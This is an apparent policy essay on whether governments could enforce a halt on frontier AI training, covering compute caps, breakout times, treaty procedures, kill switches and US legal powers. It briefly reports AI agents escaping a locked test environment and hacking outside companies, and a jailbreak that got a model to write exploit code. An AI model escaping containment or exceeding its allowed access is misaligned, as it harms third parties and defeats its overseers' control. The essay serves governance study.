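# Testing enforcement readiness before frontier AI training resumes

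## What is a readiness test, and why would one come before training resumes?

A readiness test for AI enforcement checks whether governments could act in time against someone who breaks a limit on AI training. It is meant for a situation that has not yet arisen, in which one or more governments have imposed a moratorium, a binding halt on AI training above a set limit. Those governments would eventually have to decide about resumption: whether to lift the halt or raise the limit, at once or in stages. They might make that decision depend on enforcement readiness, meaning the demonstrated ability to stop or penalise a detected violation before it achieves its aim. To demonstrate it, they would need legal powers in force, sanctions ready to issue, and exercises showing that officials can use both quickly enough.

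As of December 2026, no moratorium is in force and no such test exists, so anyone judging the idea has to rely on draft agreements, practice in other fields and hypothetical cases.

### Training runs and compute limits

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. An automated process adjusts the weights repeatedly while the model works through a very large body of data. This process is called a training run. A frontier training run is intended to match or surpass the most capable existing models, and it takes thousands of specialised chips. After training, the developer uses the model to answer users, which is called inference. Inference runs on the same kinds of chips, so an inspector cannot tell from the hardware alone whether it is being used for training or inference.

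Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic, that it uses. A compute limit caps the total FLOP a developer may spend on training one model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, has drafted a treaty around such a cap. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The cap is well below today's frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the cap.

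The cap applies to total computation, which is the number of chips multiplied by their working speed and by the time they run. A small cluster can therefore reach the same total as a large one by running longer. For this reason the draft also forbids anyone from gathering more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip). This second rule protects the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP much better than the lower one of 10²² FLOP. If each chip carries out 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the upper threshold, which is slow enough to be discouraging, but only about a week to reach the lower one.

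A compute limit also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers improve their methods. At that rate, a training run two years later could produce an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing. The draft therefore pairs the cap with restrictions on research, and governments that later set a new limit could not just reuse the old reasoning about which number is safe.

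### Detecting a violation and responding to one

Detection means learning that somebody is breaking the limit. The draft relies on chip tracking, inspections, monitoring of power consumption, whistleblowers and national intelligence to do this. Response is whatever governments do next. Response time runs from the first detection of a violation until a countermeasure takes effect, and breakout time is how long a violator needs to complete a forbidden training run.

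Good detection is not enough to stop a violation. A state might expel the inspectors and announce that it is going ahead with training, in which case everyone would know about the violation at once but still have to stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for finding covert violations "do not prevent overt violations", for which they turn to export controls and enforcement. Their main text describes verification at some length but covers enforcement much more briefly. Coalition members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. In a web summary under the same title, the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects monitoring and enforcement to draw on existing state assets and legal frameworks. A readiness test would check whether ministries and agencies can already do what this assumes.

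### Conditions proposed for lifting a halt

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, perhaps for decades. They suggest conditions governments might set for ending it, but leave the details open to debate. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, should have a years-long record of solving its problems. Experts should agree that the methods work for superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The conditions also include strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. World leaders might add requirements about unemployment, concentrated power or geopolitical instability.

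The statement on superintelligence that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 has a much shorter list. Its single sentence, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until most scientists agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it.

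Apart from public consent, these conditions mostly concern the safety of AI and its effects on society. Governments could fully satisfy the two alignment conditions without knowing whether a finance ministry can cut off a violator's funds within a week. The condition on misuse and proliferation comes closest to enforcement, since export controls on chips are an enforcement tool that someone has to run. But those controls could keep chips from the wrong buyers even if nobody had prepared for a lawful owner of chips breaking the limit. The monitored joint project would give careful developers a place to train, but it would not by itself restrain a developer who stayed outside.

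The 2025 statement arguably includes enforcement by implication, and this seems a fair reading. Scientists who agree that development *will* be done safely are predicting conduct, and their prediction fails if a reckless developer can ignore the rules. But this reading would leave computer scientists to vouch for sanctions law and crisis management, about which they have no special knowledge. Neither list names tested enforcement. A plausible reason in MIRI's case is that enforcement is part of the agreement from the start, so it would hardly appear as something new at the end.

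### The case for testing before resumption

The argument for testing before training resumes is an inference from how compute limits work, and Scher and colleagues do not make it. During a moratorium, any training run above the low cap is a violation. After training resumes, some very large runs are lawful, and a forbidden run looks just like them when it begins.

A hypothetical site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each carrying out 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours, so a training run still going the next morning would be an obvious breach. If governments raised the cap to 10²⁶, the same site could train lawfully for about eleven and a half days, even if its operator secretly intended to continue to 10²⁷, which would take almost four months. Once the run crossed the cap, officials would have to stop one job at a busy, licensed site, and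 its owner might well reply that the count was wrong or that the extra operations were inference. That dispute would delay the response. Monitoring could help. A licence might require developers to declare each run in advance, and Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that would distinguish training from inference. These measures would help officials identify a breach sooner and with more confidence, but they do not settle who gives the order to stop or what happens if the operator refuses.

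Governments also have more leverage before training resumes. During a general halt, every developer who wants to train needs the same permission, and governments can ask for a good deal in return, including cooperation with shutdown drills. Once they have granted it, they have less to bargain with. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI in July 2026, so a government that had just let the industry restart would be reluctant to stop it again over a fault in its own procedures. Resuming in stages would preserve some of the leverage, because developers would still want permission for the next stage.

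A failed response may also be hard to repair. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before a dangerous system has been trained, because afterwards they would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures. If officials discover during a real violation that a necessary order lacks a legal basis, it may be too late to fix it. In an exercise, they would face some embarrassment but have time to redraft the order.

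A critic could reply that a test just before training resumes comes far too late, because enforcement must work from the first day of the moratorium. The draft leaves existing chips in place, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that breakout time would then be short: a country that decided to defy the agreement might move fast, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if the chips and their supply chain had been dismantled. They accept this danger because they are optimistic about strong verification backed by political will to enforce. If that optimism is mistaken, enforcement could fail from the first day, and a government that first tested its response on the eve of resumption would have gone through the entire halt without knowing whether that response worked. The critic may add that if enforcement did hold throughout the halt, it had already been tested.

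The first part of this objection is right, and it is a good reason to test early. The second part is weaker. A moratorium in which nobody detects a violation gives officials no practice in responding to one, and the lack of detected violations is equally consistent with strong deterrence and with nobody having tried. Even a government that had responded well under the halt would face a different task after resumption. During the halt it would have shut down any large run, but now it must identify and stop one unlawful run among many lawful ones, under a new limit and probably with new kinds of evidence. So governments that showed readiness at the start would have to show it again for the new limits.

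### The situation in December 2026

No government has come close to testing any of this, since none has halted training. During 2026, however, people inside the leading companies began to ask for the means to slow down. Axios traces this shift to a series of disclosures. On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Chief executive Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

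A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", while each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi reproduced much of the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

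This falls short of a moratorium. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction, which could involve no halt. Still, the signatories concede that the world lacks the tools for slowing down, and they want work on those tools to begin before anyone needs them. Preparing a response to violations would be a natural part of that work, although the signatories don't name any particular tool in their request.

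The US government did intervene that summer, but to restrict access to finished models. Nolan describes two months of restrictions with few rules and little transparency, during which Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its own.

More proposals followed in the autumn. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), state legislators called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed embedding outside evaluators in each company, then coordinating among democracies, and then worldwide. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation, including limits on how fast AI systems can build their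 own successors, and called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This resembles a staged resumption of training, with a condition to meet before each stage. However, a safeguard on a model is different from a government's ability to act against a company that skips it.

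The White House has resisted. In September, Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that President Trump sees AI as a contest with China that the United States must win with minimal regulation, and that he and his allies have dismissed the labs' worries as overblown or self-serving. Congress was divided and inactive. Trump said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). On September 29 he obtained a one-page accord from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation, with "four layers of controls and auditing" and a vague reference to future laws. Officials cannot enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

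Contact with China has gone a little further than domestic law. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two governments agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which scheduled the next exchange for no later than November. A government that suspected a forbidden training run abroad would want such a channel, if only to ask for an explanation before imposing sanctions. So far, the agreed wording on AI contains no limit on training that either side could accuse the other of breaking.

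## What must a response do, and how fast?

If governments agreed on a compute limit and somebody broke it, the violator's chips would keep running while officials decided what to do. Comparing rough estimates of response time and breakout time can show where an otherwise reasonable procedure would be too slow.

### The steps of a response

Officials first have to detect the run, and whatever time the violator has already spent training is lost before the response clock starts.

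They then have to attribute the run to a site, an operator and a government. At a declared data centre this could take minutes, because a register lists the owner and the chips. Attribution is harder when the people and the hardware are in different places. Scher and colleagues mention a company in one country whose employee in a second country remotely operates chips in a third. In that case, three governments would have to work out whose order would stop the job.

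Next, somebody with the authority must choose a countermeasure, such as cutting the power or freezing the operator's funds, and somebody else must carry it out. Finally, officials must confirm that the activity has stopped. Response time strictly ends when the countermeasure takes effect, but a test should keep timing until officials confirm that it has, because nobody knows before then. Checking that the building has lost power would not be enough, since the operator may have copied the partly trained weights and continued elsewhere.

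Response time is the sum of the time for attribution, decision, action and confirmation. A government is ready if

time before detection + response time + safety margin < breakout time.

### How long a forbidden run takes

A simple formula gives the breakout time:

T = C / (N × p × u)

Here C is the total FLOP of the run, N the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The draft agreement defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second, or roughly 10¹⁵. Together, 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation carry out 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 25,000 seconds, about 7 hours, and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. A site with 10,000 chips would need about 3 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

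These results are sensitive to the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster, and 50% utilisation, so each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Under these assumptions, all the times shrink by a factor of 2.5, and a government that had planned for 29 days would arrive more than two weeks late. This is one reason to insist on a margin.

The value of C is even less certain, because a run that crosses the limit may not produce anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP below the level at which they expect danger with current algorithms, and they count between 50 and 100 models that developers had already trained above it by mid-2025. Someone who stopped just past the cap would have broken the agreement but might not have gained much. When the question is whether a response prevents harm, C should be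 the size of a dangerous run, which nobody knows. If it were 10²⁶ FLOP today, the large site would need 29 days. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, the same site would need about 10 days one year from now and little more than 3 days two years from now.

### The timetable in MIRI's draft

Under Article XI of MIRI's draft, a country that suspects a violation notifies the suspected country, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify it within 5 days. Scher and colleagues borrowed the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows 10 days for a clarification, but they think even 5 may be too many.

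If the answer does not settle the matter, the concerned country can go to the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council can call for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The host country must grant access within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, demand that the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes.

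The deadlines for clarification and access total 6 days if the Council agrees immediately. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, the inspection itself or a finding that somebody broke the rules. The table compares this timetable with the three runs above, assuming that the complaint goes out when each run begins.

| Chips at the site | Size of run | Breakout time | State of the procedure when the run ends |
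|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | Acknowledgement not due for another 29 hours |
| 10,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | Clarification not due for another 2 days |
| 100,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | Inspectors could have had access for 23 days, if the Council agreed at once |

Article X provides a quicker route by letting a country with credible information request a challenge inspection without waiting for a clarification. If the Council decided immediately, inspectors would be inside within a day, soon enough to interrupt the three-day run. But the larger site could complete three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in those 24 hours.

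At declared sites, the draft relies mainly on prevention, so it would be unfair to judge it on its dispute procedure alone. A run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The large site would pass 10²² FLOP in about four minutes, so an attentive inspector might notice an unapproved run almost at once, with nearly 7 hours left before it reached the cap. If a company were acting against its government's wishes, the police could then stop the run. The slower dispute procedure matters when the government itself is behind the run or refuses to stop it.

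### Where a suspected country can block the response

The Council takes all its active decisions by consensus, so if the suspected country is the United States or China, it can block an inspection of its own site and a finding that it broke the agreement. It can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical staff, including an order to pause a monitored training run. A country without a seat on the Council has none of these powers, although a friendly member could use them on its behalf.

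Any inspected country can also delay in smaller ways. It can wait until the last hour to acknowledge a concern and then give a useless clarification. Inspectors need its approval, though the technical body is supposed to help maintain lists of acceptable people in advance. It need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the number. It can also refuse to let inspectors in, though that would at least be an open breach rather than a suspected one.

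Article XII lets any member country with credible evidence bypass all this and take Protective Actions by itself, as long as they are necessary and proportionate. Normally the country must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it can skip them in an emergency. It must publicly explain the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, and since a finding of misuse would again need consensus, a Council member could block a ruling against itself.

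So when the suspect is one of the two leading powers, the only response it cannot veto is another country acting alone, possibly by force. Scher and colleagues hope that their deadlines are short enough for countries to wait for a ruling before acting alone. That seems reasonable for a 29-day run if the Council is willing to decide, but waiting would let a violator finish a run that takes only hours or a few days.

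Some strategists would rely on unilateral action from the start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Such sabotage needs no consensus, but it still takes time. The precedents in MIRI's draft include Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Both targeted a programme that had existed for years, which gave the attackers far longer to prepare than a training run would.

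### What changes when the limit rises

After training resumes, the part of every large run below the limit is lawful. If the limit is L and a violator wants to reach C, the time between crossing the limit and finishing is (C − L) / (N × p × u).

If a violator with 100,000 chips always aims for ten times the current limit, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP gives officials 2.6 days after the run crosses it to stop the run before it reaches its target, less than the 6 days in the draft's timetable. A limit of 10²⁵ gives them 26 days, and 10²⁶ gives them 260. Raising the limit seems to make enforcement easier, because larger violations take longer.

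This advantage disappears if data centres grow along with the limit. A site with a million chips would cut the 260 days back to 26. The advantage is also misleading if the limit rises towards a fixed dangerous level. If 10²⁷ FLOP is dangerous, the 100,000-chip site needs another 260 days after its last lawful operation under a limit of 10²⁶, but only 145 under a limit of 5 × 10²⁶. The violator could continue training a model it had trained lawfully, without starting a suspicious new run.

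Scher and colleagues anticipate a version of this problem and set a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. The large site would reach that cap in 42 minutes, so controlling such a run would depend almost entirely on approval beforehand.

The calculation therefore needs new values at each stage for the limit, for the largest sites and for the level considered dangerous.

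### Preparing the steps in advance

Some of the delay comes from arguing about whether the facts justify a response. Governments can have much of this argument beforehand by agreeing on triggers. The draft already includes an important one. It presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the violator intended. After resumption, a licence could require an alert when a training run had used 90% of its compute allowance. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the 100,000-chip site would need almost three more days to reach it, giving officials time to check the compute count and prepare to stop the run.

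Delegation could speed up the decision itself. The draft lets the Council delegate specific powers to the technical body, whose director-general can already tighten the training limits alone for thirty days if inaction would pose a security risk. With a similar temporary power to halt a suspected run, the director-general would not have to wait for the Council, whose deliberation has no deadline. But each Council member would keep its veto over the technical body, so the parties would also have to agree that a suspected member cannot vote on its own case. The official giving the order would need legal powers already in force, and any financial penalties would take effect sooner if the lists of targets were ready.

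The action step would be fastest if officials could switch off the chips remotely, but they currently have no general way to do this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that companies can turn off individual servers, but that very capable AI systems run across many of them, with "no single plug to pull".

Scher and colleagues consider two designs that could give governments this ability. With mutual kill switches, the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's clusters. With a licensing system, chips would need regular approval from several countries to continue working. Licensing has an advantage when one party is obstructive, because any licensing country can let its approval lapse without the others agreeing to an order to stop. The interval between approvals determines how much computation a violator can complete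 before the chips stop working. With daily renewal, 100,000 chips could complete about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after their last approval, well over the draft's cap. With hourly renewal, they could complete about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Such hardware is not ready to be used against a determined government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state, with weaker versions possible in months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in checking where chips are. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if they were allowed in, whereas remote checks need new chips or an additional processor. If training resumed early, a response would therefore depend largely on people at the site and on whether the host country let them act.

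### Plan A's answer, and its critics

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a more elaborate scheme. The United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. Training continues under supervision and data centres keep growing, so the two countries face much the same task as governments would after a moratorium.

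According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project's forecasters estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, there would be plenty of time to respond to hidden sites. The response would need to be much faster if a country misused large, known data centres.

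In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, said that under the deal research data centres would publish logs of their activity in real time, so that rival companies and foreign governments could spot a dangerous project almost immediately. He prefers this to monthly audits, which would give a cheater a month between visits. Governments would answer most disputes with diplomacy, and perhaps with tariffs. New data centres would be built on foreign soil, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and their chips would stop working unless they received codes from the rival country. As a last resort, governments could destroy each other's new data centres, which would be less likely to start a world war than missiles landing in Virginia.

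Tom Davidson doubts that this would be quick enough. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he points out that under the plan the world's computing capacity would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. If the deal broke down, an explosion that would have taken a year without it might take two weeks in 2033 and as little as a day in 2040. A delay of several days at any one stage, whether in detecting the violation, deciding to destroy the data centres or destroying them, could be fatal. The violator might also have disabled the shut-off mechanism, or copied its weights elsewhere before losing the site.

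The decision worries Davidson most. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks might well make a country hesitate to enforce this deal, because if it destroyed its rival's data centres it would expect to lose its own, and much of its economy with them. Kokotajlo replies that the losses are meant to be severe, to keep governments from destroying computers over a trade dispute, and that governments would still accept them if they were frightened enough. But he concedes that if the danger looked moderate, other countries might be "too chicken" to act and hope for the best. That concession is serious because early evidence about a new AI system is likely to be ambiguous, and several days of argument could use up all the time available.

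The online essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how countries would see a problem and how they could destroy the hardware, but hardly says how they would settle a disagreement in between. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company's research alarms American regulators, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. One of the scenario's authors responded that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even this loose arrangement would be better than no deal.

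Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that better monitoring does not create legal authority or the capacity to enforce anything. This seems right. MIRI's draft has a procedure for reaching a decision, but a powerful suspect can block it. Plan A gives each power the means to act without the other's consent, but each must decide in the middle of a crisis when to use them.

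### The risk of acting on a false alarm

Davidson suggests a radical way to speed up the decision. As computing capacity grows, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. Only the weapons would then limit the speed of the response, but the response would be no more reliable than the system's ability to detect violations.

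Even a very accurate detector produces many false alarms if it makes enough checks. If a system checked 1,000 sites once a day and wrongly reported a violation in one check out of 10,000, it would raise about 36 false alarms a year. If it also caught the year's one real violation, only about one alarm in 37 would be genuine. Daily checks would be too infrequent to catch a seven-hour run, but hourly checks would raise the number of false alarms to 876 a year. A second, independent measurement would remove many of these but would take some time.

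The warning signs are also harder to read than those of a nuclear attack. Radar can detect missiles in flight, whereas the essay on Plan A compares an AI alarm to hearing of a missile launch from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. Friedman fears that data centres built to be easy to destroy would make this worse, because a government that believed it was about to lose them might strike first, or a false alarm might lead to their rapid destruction.

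Officials should need more certainty for a response they can't undo. If they pause a training job by mistake, the developer can restart it from a saved copy and loses some hours of work. It would therefore make sense to let a technical official, or even an automatic system, order a pause on fairly weak evidence, as long as somebody has to review it within a day. Bombing a data centre or permanently disabling its chips should require stronger evidence, and a pause that holds would give political leaders time to decide whether anything so drastic is necessary. But a pause may also interrupt service to customers who rely on the same chips, and a country that could stop a rival's computers on weak evidence might be tempted to do it for commercial reasons.

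## Are the legal powers to respond already in force?

An official who orders a pause needs a law that allows it, and a legislature would probably need longer than 29 days to pass one. Readiness therefore depends on standing authority, meaning legal powers already in force. In June 2026 the US government used an existing export-control law against Anthropic, and the company withdrew two AI models the same evening.

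### A checklist for standing authority

A statute can be in force and still be useless in an emergency, for instance if nobody knows who may sign the order. The following checklist gives examples of questions a reviewer could ask about each power that a government says it would use.

| Element | What the reviewer asks | What would count as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Power in force | Does the law cover training above the limit, or only exporting, selling or releasing a model? | The provision itself, and a written legal opinion applying it to a sample case |
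| Named official | Who signs the order, and who signs if that person is away? | A current delegation of authority that includes deputies |
| Trigger | What event allows the official to act? | A written threshold, such as an unapproved run above 10²² FLOP |
| Evidence standard | How certain must the official be, and on the basis of which records? | A sample evidence file that government lawyers accept |
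| Route to court | Where can the operator appeal, and does the order stay in force meanwhile? | The name of the court and the rule on suspending orders |
| Expiry | Will the power last through the next stage of resumption? | The expiry date, or the date by which somebody must renew it |

A power should fail the test if it lacks any of the six, because even a precise trigger is useless if no one is authorized to sign. A compute limit is a number, so lawmakers can define the most likely violation quite precisely, which leaves the operator less to dispute. Governments may still want broad discretion because they cannot foresee every violation, and that is a good reason to keep a general emergency power in reserve.

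### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. Two days later, Amazon told the government that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models could do the same. Administration officials considered the jailbreak a threat to national security.

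Accounts of 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at the company said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. On this account, the call was an informal ultimatum that came before the written order, and Anthropic let the deadline pass.

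The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any "foreign person", wherever located. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, as News Times reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the US deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore also covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

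On 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again but kept the restrictions on Fable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

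### What the June order shows about readiness

The government needed no new statute to go from a warning to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day. The shutdown came less than five hours after the written order. A response that takes just over a day from the first warning would catch the three-day run in the earlier examples but miss the seven-hour one. *Trump's Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible* (Krueger, 2026) bases its conclusion on this shutdown.

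That conclusion goes too far, because the order covered who could use a finished model and went to an American company that disagreed with it but obeyed. Anthropic had ignored the phone call and complied with the letter, which suggests that formal authority matters. But a developer determined to finish a secret run might ignore both.

The order would also be much less effective against training. It ended access for everybody only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, whereas a company knows the nationality of the engineers on a training run. A company that received the same letter during a forbidden run could move its foreign staff to other work and continue with American engineers and chips, without exporting anything.

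The legal basis was uncertain even for restricting access to a model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company confidentially that it now needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters to control chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology.

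The central dispute was whether a person who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received an export. Such a user never sees the weights or the source code, and Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can extract some of the technology by training their own models on large numbers of answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because some answers might themselves contain controlled information, but doubted that it extended to all remote use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the order was on "very shaky legal ground" (quoted in *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

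No court settled the matter, so the next official to send such a letter will face the same doubts. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled. The company dropped the case once the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The order does well on two points of the checklist, since a named official signed it and the underlying statute has no expiry date. The power was in force, but its scope was doubtful. The trigger was unclear because Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence use he feared. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. The statute also exempts export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so challengers mostly have to argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

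### American powers that could reach a training run

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the June order, is more useful against a violator abroad. Commerce can stop sales of chips and spare parts, but this would not stop a run on chips already installed. It has less control over foreigners who rent American chips remotely. Commerce guidance from May 2025 warns cloud companies that they may need a licence to let certain foreign customers train models for military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction. That warning would not obviously cover a forbidden civilian run. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access, but a reviewer should count that power only once the bill is law.

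The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block property and prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president could therefore use it to freeze a foreign developer's American assets or forbid American firms to supply that developer. The Act would be poorly suited to stopping a training run that involves only Americans. The emergency also lapses after a year unless the president renews it, so the last item on the checklist needs to be rechecked regularly.

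In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post about pacing argues that the ruling bodes ill for any new use of the act, because the justices applied this doctrine to the president himself. That somewhat overstates the decision, since the other three justices in the majority did not rely on the doctrine. The ruling also left alone the powers to freeze assets and ban transactions, which a government would need here. But using IEEPA to halt training at an American company would be at least as novel as using it to impose tariffs.

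The Defense Production Act is the most likely existing basis for acting against a domestic training run. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the president may control the distribution of materials and facilities essential to national defence. If the government claimed the necessary chips for its own AI project, this might effectively ban frontier training elsewhere. One commenter objects that Congress wrote this power to make factories produce more, and that using it to make data centres do less would reverse its purpose. According to a May 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the act is also unlikely to provide a stable basis for a government review of AI models. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

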